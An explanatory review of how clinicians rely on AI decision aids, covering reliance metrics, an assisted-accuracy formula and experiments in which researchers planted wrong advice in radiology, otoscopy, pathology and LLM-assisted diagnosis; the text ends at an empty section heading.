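# How clinicians respond to AI decision aids, and what deployment studies of clinical decision support show

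## What decision aids do and how reliance on them is measured

A clinical decision aid, also called clinical decision support, is software that gives a clinician output about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. The output may be a circle on a scan, a warning in a prescribing system, a number or a page of text. The clinician can act on it, overrule it or ignore it, whereas a device such as an implanted defibrillator acts by itself. An aid's standalone accuracy, meaning how often it is right without a clinician, therefore doesn't determine on its own whether the aid helps patients. Assisted performance, meaning how well clinicians do when they have the aid, also depends on which output they follow.

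### Marks, alerts, scores and written advice

Image marks direct attention to part of a picture, as when breast-screening software circles a suspicious spot on a mammogram. Alerts interrupt a clinician's work. For example, a doctor who orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy gets a warning window and has to cancel the order or dismiss the warning. How much attention such warnings deserve depends on their positive predictive value, the share of them that are true. Risk scores condense measurements into a number. Hospital software may, for instance, combine pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate to estimate how likely a patient on the ward is to deteriorate.

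The newest form of decision aid is written advice from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to generate written answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4, a 2023-generation model, to use on written test cases. Physicians pasted in a case and received five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven suggested next steps.

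These forms overlap. Many alerts are risk scores with a cut-off, and an image mark is usually also based on a probability, so someone has chosen the level at which the mark appears. The clinician sees no mark for a finding just below that level.

### One decision, from the patient to the prescription

A test case from Swedish primary care shows how a decision aid fits between patient data and action. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) told physicians and medical students about an 18-month-old boy who had had earache and a cold for three days, and showed them a photograph of an eardrum. They had to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection, and acute infection. The aid displayed a probability for each diagnosis beside the photograph. The physician looks at the photograph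 and the probabilities, decides on a diagnosis, and then prescribes antibiotics if it is acute infection or sends the family home if it is not.

Some errors begin before the physician reads the aid's output. Earwax, bad light or a struggling child can spoil the photograph, and a still picture does not show how the eardrum moves, which a sure diagnosis usually requires. The software may then give the highest probability to the wrong diagnosis. The physician can also make mistakes when she uses the output. She may see a normal eardrum, read "acute infection" beside it and prescribe antibiotics that William does not need. She may be certain of an infection, read a correct "normal" and prescribe anyway. Or, if the aid covers only three diagnoses, she may check only for those and miss a swelling behind the ear.

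Prescribing because the aid wrongly showed an infection is an error of commission, which means doing something wrong because the aid advised it. Missing the swelling is an error of omission, which means failing to notice or act because the aid gave no prompt. Both result from automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight relative to other evidence. The vocabulary predates medical AI and comes from human-factors research on aviation and other automated work. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance on it "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Later reviews such as *Explain To Decide* (2023) class both as inappropriate reliance.

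Experiments mostly use two narrower terms that apply to a single judgement. Over-reliance means abandoning a correct judgement for wrong advice, or accepting wrong advice unchecked. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong judgement despite correct advice. The physician who overrode the correct "normal" under-relied on the aid. The one who missed the swelling over-relied on it, because she took the absence of a prompt for a negative finding.

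These terms all describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers measure by questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts her bank adviser but still concludes that following his advice is her best option. People can also trust an adviser and not follow the advice. High trust ratings from clinicians are therefore poor evidence of whether they follow the right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured behavior. In 20 of them the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, so medical researchers can adopt the methods with more confidence than the percentages.

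### When judgement and advice differ

The standard method comes from research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears an "advisor" and then decides. The participant gives a first judgement, sees the advice and gives a final judgement. Schemmer and colleagues worked out what researchers can learn from this sequence when each of the three answers is either right or wrong. Only cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ are informative, and these end in one of four ways. The counts below come from the Swedish study, in which 259 physicians and students each judged 21 photographs without the aid and then again with it. Without telling the participants, one of the researchers had made up the aid's output, which was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

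| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switching | 784 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect staying (under-reliance) | 746 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct staying | 148 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect switching (over-reliance) | 174 |

Participants corrected 784 of 1,530 wrong first judgements (51%) after right advice, and abandoned 174 of 322 right ones (54%) after wrong advice. Hedman and colleagues express the second result as an "automation bias" of 1.2, the ratio of the 174 right judgements abandoned to the 148 kept. This ratio falls from 1.4 among medical students, who abandoned about 58% of their right judgements, to 0.9 among physicians with at least eleven years of experience, who abandoned about 47%.

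Agreement between a clinician and an aid doesn't show whether the clinician relied on the aid. If a physician diagnoses an infection, the aid then shows an infection, and she keeps her diagnosis, she may be an expert who ignored the display or someone who copies whatever it shows. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave such cases out of their measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which lay people told colds, influenza and dengue apart, does the same. A correct final answer also can't be credited to the advice if the first answer and the advice were both wrong. Leaving out the cases where both were right or both were wrong removes about two thirds of the 5,439 pairs of Swedish judgements, and only 322 of the remaining 1,852 bear on over-reliance.

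Many studies still count cases in which the person's first answer agreed with the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments use what they call the traditional view, which treats every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was. By this rule, participants in the Swedish data over-relied in 75% of the cases with wrong advice and under-relied in 22% of those with right advice, which makes them look too trusting. But in 411 of the 585 cases behind that 75%, the first answer was also wrong. Counting only cases in which the first answer disagreed with the advice gives 54% over-reliance and 49% under-reliance, so participants abandoned right answers at about the same rate as they kept wrong ones. An over-reliance percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases are in the denominator.

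Agreement between a person and an AI can be harmful even though it is uninformative. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied teams of experienced quiz players who wrote down an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI programs. When one of the programs matched a team's wrong first answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Clinicians may well also be harder to correct after a decision aid agrees with their mistake, though the study used trivia questions rather than clinical cases.

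Some experiments report a single number for reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two common ones: the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the advised one, and the weight of advice, which is how far they shift towards the advice on a continuous scale. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one, which at least excludes cases where the two agree. A rate of this kind is 52% for the Swedish table. This figure combines 784 changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one with 174 changes from right to wrong.

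People who follow an aid equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they depart from the aid exactly where it is wrong, but 33.3% if they depart only where it is right.

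### What assisted accuracy depends on

The four outcomes lead to a simple formula for assisted accuracy. Let h be the clinician's unaided accuracy and a the accuracy of the aid. Let c be the share of wrong first judgements that right advice corrects, and w the share of right first judgements that the clinician abandons for wrong advice. (Schemmer and colleagues report c under the name relative AI reliance, and 1 − w as relative self-reliance.) Assisted accuracy T is then

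T = h + a(1 − h)c − (1 − a)hw

Without the aid, the clinician is right in a share h of cases. When she is wrong, the aid is right in a share a of cases, and she accepts its correction in a share c of those, which raises her accuracy by (1 − h)ac. When she is right, the aid is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, and she switches to its answer in a share w of those, which lowers her accuracy by h(1 − a)w. The formula assumes that the clinician and the aid make errors independently, and that she keeps her answer whenever the aid agrees with it.

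A clinician who is right about 800 of 1,000 patients without an aid has h = 0.80. Suppose c and w are both 0.5, close to what the Swedish study found. If the aid is right 90% of the time, she gets correct advice on 180 of her 200 errors and fixes 90. She also gets wrong advice on 80 of her 800 correct judgements and abandons 40. She ends with 850 right, or 85%. If the aid is right only 70% of the time, she fixes 70 errors but abandons 120 correct judgements and ends at 75%, below the 80% she reaches without it.

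Both results lie exactly halfway between the clinician's accuracy and the aid's. Whenever c equals w, the formula reduces to T = h + c(a − h), a weighted average of the two accuracies, which cannot exceed the higher one. A clinician who follows wrong advice as readily as right advice therefore gains from an aid only if it is more accurate than she is, and she would then do better still by always following it. To be more accurate than both the aid and herself working alone, she must tell good advice from bad, so that c is larger than w.

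Discrimination of this kind can greatly improve accuracy. If the same clinician, using the same 70% accurate aid, accepts 70% of its corrections (c = 0.7) and only 20% of its misleading advice (w = 0.2), she reaches 85% accuracy. That is the same as she achieved with the 90% accurate aid when she followed it half the time, regardless of whether it was right. In general, an aid helps when a/(1 − a) is larger than h/(1 − h) multiplied by w/c. The aid must therefore be right more than about 53% of the time to help this clinician, and more than 89% of the time to help one with c = 0.3 and w = 0.6.

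Whether people can tell an aid's right advice from its wrong advice depends partly on the aid. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn to spot, from random errors. If the errors are purely random, the best policy is to follow either the person or the aid in every case, whichever is more accurate on average. In their experiment, 200 online participants sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and those whose aid gave no explanation showed little ability to tell right advice from wrong. They accepted 30% of the aid's corrections and abandoned 28% of their own right answers when the aid disagreed. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% of right answers that participants kept as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Stubbornness explains it just as well, since someone who never looked at the advice would have kept all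 of their right answers.

Clinicians' errors and the aid's errors are rarely exactly independent, because a case that is hard for a clinician is often hard for software too. In the Swedish study, participants working without the aid were right about 67% of the photographs that the aid got right, but only about 41% of those it got wrong. The participant and the aid were both wrong in 8.4% of judgements, compared with the 5.2% expected if their errors were independent. For each extra case in which both fail, there is one fewer clinician error for the aid to correct and one fewer aid error that could mislead a clinician who was right. If d is the extra share of cases in which both fail, T changes by −d(c − w).

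In the worked example c equals w, so the 85% and the 75% do not depend on how much the errors overlap. Overlap can lower the discerning clinician's accuracy, however. If the 70% aid is wrong in every case in which she is wrong, it cannot correct any of her errors, and her accuracy falls from 85% to 78%, which is lower than without the aid. Overlap also lowers the highest accuracy she could reach. A clinician at 80% who handled every disagreement with a 90% aid perfectly would reach 98% if the errors were independent, but 90% if all the aid's errors were in cases she also got wrong. The values of c and w may also vary between cases. Before seeing any advice, participants in the Swedish study were less confident about the photographs the aid got wrong (3.2 on a six-point scale, against 4.0 for the others), and people may give up a right answer more easily when they are unsure of it.

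Written advice can overlap with a physician's own answer because of how the physician uses the model. In one arm of the GPT-4 trial, physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the model was instructed to analyze the case independently before comparing. Everett and colleagues read the transcripts and saw signs that the model's analysis still followed what the physician had typed. A second opinion produced this way will tend to repeat the physician's mistakes.

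With the Swedish figures, the formula gives an assisted accuracy of 75%. Hedman and colleagues also report 75% in their text, but the counts in their table give 70%, and they do not explain the difference. By those counts, the shortfall comes from cases where the participant and the aid agreed, in which the formula assumes the participant's answer stays the same. In 284 cases, the participant was right at first and the aid was also right, but the participant's second answer was wrong. Over-reliance does not explain these errors. People who read the same difficult pictures twice, in a new order, do not always give the same answers, and this may also account for some of the 174 right answers apparently lost to wrong advice.

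### Before and after, from the start, or with planted errors

In the before-and-after design, participants make a judgement, see the advice and then judge again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis use this design, because c and w cannot be calculated without a first judgement. Its weakness is that committing to an answer changes what people do next. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 archived X-rays of dogs. A red triangle appeared beside every finding that a neural network rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the triangles from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

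The eight radiologists who committed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that had differed from the software's. The triangles had more influence when radiologists saw them from the start. That group marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, against 65% in the group that committed first. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the group with immediate triangles was more accurate when the software was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants these gaps are uncertain, and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same, 91% and 90%, below the software's own 94%. Still, an experiment that asks for a first judgement may understate how much an aid influences clinicians when its marks are on the screen from the start. Such an experiment is also poorly suited to detecting errors of omission, because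 clinicians have finished searching the image before the aid can narrow their search.

How often clinicians change their answers seems to depend heavily on how the second judgement is collected. The radiologists could see their earlier answers and leave them unchanged. The Swedish participants judged each photograph afresh and changed about half of the answers that differed from the aid's. The two figures do not isolate the effect of the procedure, because the radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, may also have had better reason to keep their answers than the Swedish physicians and students, who diagnosed about 64% of eardrums correctly.

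Showing advice from the start is closer to how many aids work in a clinic, and it is well suited to testing whether clinicians perform better with the aid than a comparable group does without it. But because researchers don't know what each clinician would have concluded alone, they can measure only the net result, T against h, and cannot separate corrections from losses. An aid that corrects many wrong diagnoses and causes nearly as many new errors would produce about the same net result as one that nobody uses.

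Fogliato and colleagues found a partial way round this by using the 60% cut-off. Findings that the network rated at 59% and 61% should be about equally likely to be real, but only those at 61% were marked with a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the share of findings they marked as present rose from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who recorded their own judgement first, it rose from 25% to 40%. Such a large jump at an arbitrary cut-off is hard to attribute to differences in the X-rays, so it shows the triangle's influence without requiring an initial judgement from the radiologists. The method does not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence.

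The GPT-4 trial also compared the two orders, using written cases. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's answer and 82% after. The three-point gap between 85% and 82% could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The model alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. Seeing good advice early helped on average, but the trial could show little about how the same physicians would have done with bad advice, because the model was seldom wrong enough.

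A good aid errs too rarely for an experiment to observe many responses to its errors, so researchers deliberately include errors, which they can do with either order of presentation. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that classified about 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they picked the reviews so that participants saw as much wrong advice as right. Hedman and colleagues wrote three errors into 21 answers. The experimenter can choose the error and show the same one to every participant, which makes this the best way to measure w and to compare groups of clinicians.

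Researchers cannot insert wrong advice into the records of real patients, so experiments with inserted errors use test cases. Such an experiment cannot show how often an aid errs in practice, or whether its real errors resemble the invented ones. Participants may also notice that an aid is wrong half the time and discount its advice more than they would a reliable aid's. Even a study with many participants may test only a few errors. The Swedish study has 777 responses to wrong advice, but they concern only three photographs, all of them hard to read, and another three might have given a noticeably different w. The c and w from such an experiment can go into the formula, but the aid's accuracy has to be measured on the patients for whom clinicians will use it.

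## Experiments on following wrong advice

Electrocardiographs have long printed an automatic diagnosis beside the trace of the heart's electrical activity, so researchers could study wrong computer advice well before current AI. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai and colleagues had hospital residents read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's diagnosis. When the printout contained a wrong finding, the residents agreed with it about two thirds of the time, but they made the same error about a third of the time without seeing the printout. The software's influence is the difference between these rates, so the first rate alone would overstate it by about a factor of two. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* describes the same kind of mistake in Swedish primary care, where patients received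 inappropriate anticoagulants after a false computer diagnosis.

Goddard and colleagues (2012) systematically reviewed the early experiments on automation bias. Several of these counted "negative consultations", in which a clinician drops a right answer after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the review's range for these as 6% to 11% across medical specialties and compares it with its own figure of 7%. That 7% is a share of all readings. Calculated the same way, the 54% over-reliance in the Swedish eardrum study would be 3%.

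Rosbach and colleagues also quote a pooled estimate, which they credit to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong output from a decision aid raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. As a relative increase, that would raise a clinician's error rate from 20% to about 25%. Most of this early work concerned yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few of the tasks involved images.

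### The same advice from a colleague or a machine

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clinicians defer to a computer more readily than to a person. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant viewed eight archived chest X-rays online, along with a short history and a suggested diagnosis for each patient. The suggested diagnosis was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

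Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI system made no detectable difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed an AI system had produced it, but they followed it just as often.

Gaube and colleagues call a physician "susceptible" who got both wrong-advice cases wrong. By this rule, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were susceptible, while 28% and 17% got both cases right. Two cases per person are too few to show that these groups are distinct types of physician. By these figures, radiologists answered about half of the wrong-advice cases correctly. If every radiologist had an even chance of being right on each case, about a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter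 would get both right, which is close to what happened. For the other physicians, the same calculation predicts 39% and 14%, close to the observed 42% and 17%. A hospital therefore could not use a test this short to identify the doctors a decision aid is likely to mislead. Gaube and colleagues also found that none of the personal characteristics they measured, such as years of experience, significantly predicted susceptibility.

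### Mammograms with a simulated aid

Gaube and colleagues gave every participant wrong advice twice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did so 12 times. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer and helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram and displayed a heatmap that the radiologist could switch off. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The 12 wrong suggestions were among the remaining 40.

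| Experience | Radiologists | Correct rating after a right suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy. When they were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist rated two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly and a very experienced one five or six. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. On Dratsch and colleagues' index of bias for these cases, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five members. They had on average more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair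 Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the radiological society that published the study.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the aid's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Part of this 60-point gap comes from right suggestions raising accuracy above its unaided level, so wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by less than 60 points. The size of each effect is unknown because nobody read the mammograms without the aid. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of both sets correctly on their own, right suggestions corrected about half of their errors, and wrong suggestions turned about two thirds of their correct ratings into errors (c = 0.49 and w = 0.67, in the notation of the formula for assisted accuracy). If their unaided accuracy was 40%, right suggestions corrected about two thirds of their errors, and wrong suggestions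 turned about half of their correct ratings into errors. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, w would be lower than these estimates.

A smaller reader study did include unaided readings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers assess 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were false and pointed to harmless variations in the vessels. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers correctly called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it, so they lost at least 12 of 19 correct answers, or 63%. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. As in mammography, the effect was smaller among more experienced readers, but each group had too few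 people to establish that experts are immune.

The mammography figures also do not transfer directly to a screening clinic. The system was a simulation with invented mistakes, and radiologists might accept a real program's errors more or less often. Scoring by exact BI-RADS category is stricter than patient care requires, because moving a mammogram from "negative" to "benign" changes the score without changing the woman's care.

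Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce. Inexperienced radiologists in the experiment rated about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly, less than the aid's own 70%. If the aid had erred in 5% of cases and they had reacted to each suggestion as they did in the experiment, they would have rated about 77% correctly. The total damage therefore depends heavily on the error rate, which the researchers set.

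Radiologists would probably react differently to an aid that is seldom wrong. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but radiologists who use a good aid every day might trust it more and follow a larger share of its rare errors than the participants did. They might also take more care, since real patients depend on them. The experiment does not show which effect is larger. Sánchez takes it as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not estimate how much this matters in routine screening. The same limit applies to a 2026 mammography experiment with six readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the AI in that experiment was wrong 30% of the time and that half of the cases were malignant.

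### Wrong language-model advice for trained physicians

Among the safeguards that Dratsch has proposed is teaching users how the system reasons. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had already had training of this kind. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint that became a paper in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. (Other trials have tested remedies at the moment of use, such as nudges in a second trial by Qazi's group and explanations in one by Jabbour and colleagues.)

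Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written test cases and could consult conventional resources as well as advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half of the physicians could see the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group read it, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments graded each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

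Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is a gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which a statistical model adjusted for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians per group, chance imbalances can easily shift a result by two or three points. The adjusted gap is larger than the raw one, which suggests that chance had slightly favoured the group with the flawed advice. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a raw gap of 14.4 points and an adjusted gap of 18.3.

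Both versions of the gap understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the "flawed" group were sound. If physicians in that group did as well as the other group on their three sound cases, an overall mean of 73.3% implies a score of about 62% on the three flawed ones, 23 points lower than on the sound ones. If only the 70% who consulted the model could be misled by it, the loss among them was about 33 points. These rough calculations assume that the flawed and sound cases were equally difficult and that physicians consulted the model equally often on both.

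Qazi and colleagues interpret the loss as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that wrong information from any source misleads physicians. A doctor may also abandon a good diagnosis after reading a specialist's confident but mistaken note, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial compared wrong and right advice from the same LLM, so the groups differed in the quality of the information, not its source.

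A third group would separate the two explanations. It would receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word and just as easy to consult, but attributed to an experienced colleague. If its scores fell as far as those of the group that believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the loss would be due to wrong information. Only a larger loss in the ChatGPT group would show that physicians give advice too much weight because it comes from software. Gaube and colleagues made this comparison for chest X-rays and found no larger loss when the advice was attributed to AI, which supports the wrong-information explanation. However, their 2021 study used short written diagnoses, and physicians may respond differently to an LLM's fluent argument.

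The objection matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since the patient is harmed either way. A hospital can warn physicians about machines if they trust machines too much, but such a warning is likely to achieve little if they give too much weight to any plausible advice. In that case, it matters more that the advice is right or that physicians form their own view before reading it.

The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped because, as Sánchez notes, everyone in it had been trained. The physicians might have done even worse without the course. No group worked without the model, so the results also do not show whether three sound and three flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than no recommendations.

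### Learning from outcomes

In all these experiments, participants could detect bad advice only by judging it against the case. Clinicians in practice sometimes learn how a patient fared, which could reveal that an aid is faulty. In two experiments with invented patients, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians immediate feedback on every decision. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as highly or poorly sensitive to a new drug for a fictitious disease, but the labels were meaningless. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

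In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labelled "highly sensitive" or "poorly sensitive". The drug therefore raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in both groups, and the best policy was to treat everyone. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "poorly sensitive" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. On average, between six and seven fewer of the 30 "poorly sensitive" patients recovered than if physicians had treated them all.

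The physicians' own treatment choices made the AI's false labels look true. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the "poorly sensitive" group. A physician who compared overall recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. The average physician left only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had very few untreated cases to compare.

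This explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which the drug was useless. Overall recoveries were the same under both labels because 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of "highly sensitive" and 37% of "poorly sensitive" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero. On average, they left about 19 "poorly sensitive" patients untreated, and most of those recovered too, so the physicians could have seen that the drug did nothing. Those who had treated more patients rated the drug as more effective, with a correlation of 0.57 for the "poorly sensitive" group. People often credit a treatment when they have given it frequently and recovery is common anyway.

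The physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability after seeing all 60 outcomes. Neither that rating nor their general attitude toward AI predicted how strongly they followed the labels.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable interpretation. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had no hint that anyone doubted the system. Some deference was reasonable at the start, but it is harder to defend after 60 patients, and it does not justify the effectiveness ratings, which concerned outcomes the physicians had just seen. The study also had no group that saw the same labels without the mention of AI, so the objection to Qazi's trial applies here too. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version with lay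 participants, where AI was not part of the story in the same way, so a label alone may be enough to produce it.

Direct feedback on the advice, which clinicians rarely get, did not prevent over-reliance either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject LLM-generated recommendations for 21 fictional patients. After each answer, participants saw whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost ten points. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 16% of the right ones. Their trust in the recommendations fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole series, although more than half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations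 less than the right ones, so they had some sense of which were bad, but they often accepted them anyway. They did not give their own diagnosis first, and most were nurses, whose main task is not usually independent diagnosis, so the 50% does not measure how often participants abandoned a correct judgement.

### When clinicians keep their own answer

Küper and colleagues (2025), however, found that dermatologists in an online experiment relied little on AI. Low reliance limits the harm from wrong advice but also reduces the benefit of correct advice.

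The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues at first seems to show the same reluctance. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because direct DNA sequencing, which can guide treatment, requires at least 25% tumour cells. Participants first made their estimates without help from software. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from a working image-analysis program. The program was accurate on about half of the images and well off on the rest, and the researchers had not planted its errors. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

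If an estimate counts as correct when it falls on the right side of 25%, participants switched to the program's side in only 67 of 560 readings. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. But their estimates moved a great deal. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the program's had a weight of 0.44. A pathologist who first says 60% and then sees 40% will end up near 50%, which is a large move toward the program but still above 25%. How heavily these experts relied on the aid therefore depends on whether reliance is measured by changed decisions or by changed estimates.

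The choice also affects whether the program seems to have helped. The average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12, but of the 67 switches across the 25% line, 29 corrected an error and 38 created one. Those 38 are the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues compare with Goddard's range. Some of the switches may be variation between two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart, but there is no sign of a benefit from following the program at the threshold that matters for sequencing.

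### Experience, time pressure, confidence and task

Inexperienced clinicians followed wrong advice more often in the mammography and brain-scan experiments, as did medical students in the Swedish eardrum study. The most extreme figures come from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a preprint in which 21 clinicians judged real archived records of children with possible autism. When the software suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The reported percentages imply only four decisions by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians, so the study adds little evidence for the pattern.

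Experts may be more accurate than novices after wrong advice because they knew the right answer more often to begin with, not because they resist advice better. Even if both groups abandon the same share of their right answers, the experts have more left. The pathology experiment avoids this problem because it measured how far each person moved from their own first estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignored the program) to 1 (adopted its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under five years to over 15. The difference between the least and most experienced would be 0.18, against an average reliance of 0.51, so experience reduced reliance but did not remove most of it.

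Time pressure increased reliance on the same scale from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants abandoned right answers equally often, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the final estimates missed the true value by 28 points with the countdown and by 19 points without it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for increased reliance, because with so few cases and so much variation among them, a gap of that size could easily be chance. A ten-second countdown also does not closely resemble the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of patients waiting.

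Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates moved slightly less towards the program's estimate, while those who were more confident after seeing it had moved more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that being confident while using the aid makes people rely on it more, but the reverse may be true, because people have reason to feel surer of an answer after bringing it into line with a second opinion. In the chest X-ray study, physicians were less confident in wrong diagnoses than in right ones, so they often had some doubt about the wrong answers they gave.

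The effect of wrong advice also depends on the task. In the chest X-ray study, wrong advice did the most damage on images with an abnormality behind the heart or at the top of the lung, where doctors are known to miss things. A physician who does not think to look there has no finding of their own to compare with a wrong diagnosis. Sánchez proposes that a mark on an image is safer than a written diagnosis, because a clinician can check the marked spot with little effort, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, and being able to check a mark easily does not always prevent errors. In the brain-scan study, the inexperienced readers could look straight at each falsely marked vessel, but many of them still did not dismiss the mark.

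## Cases in which wrong output was followed in practice

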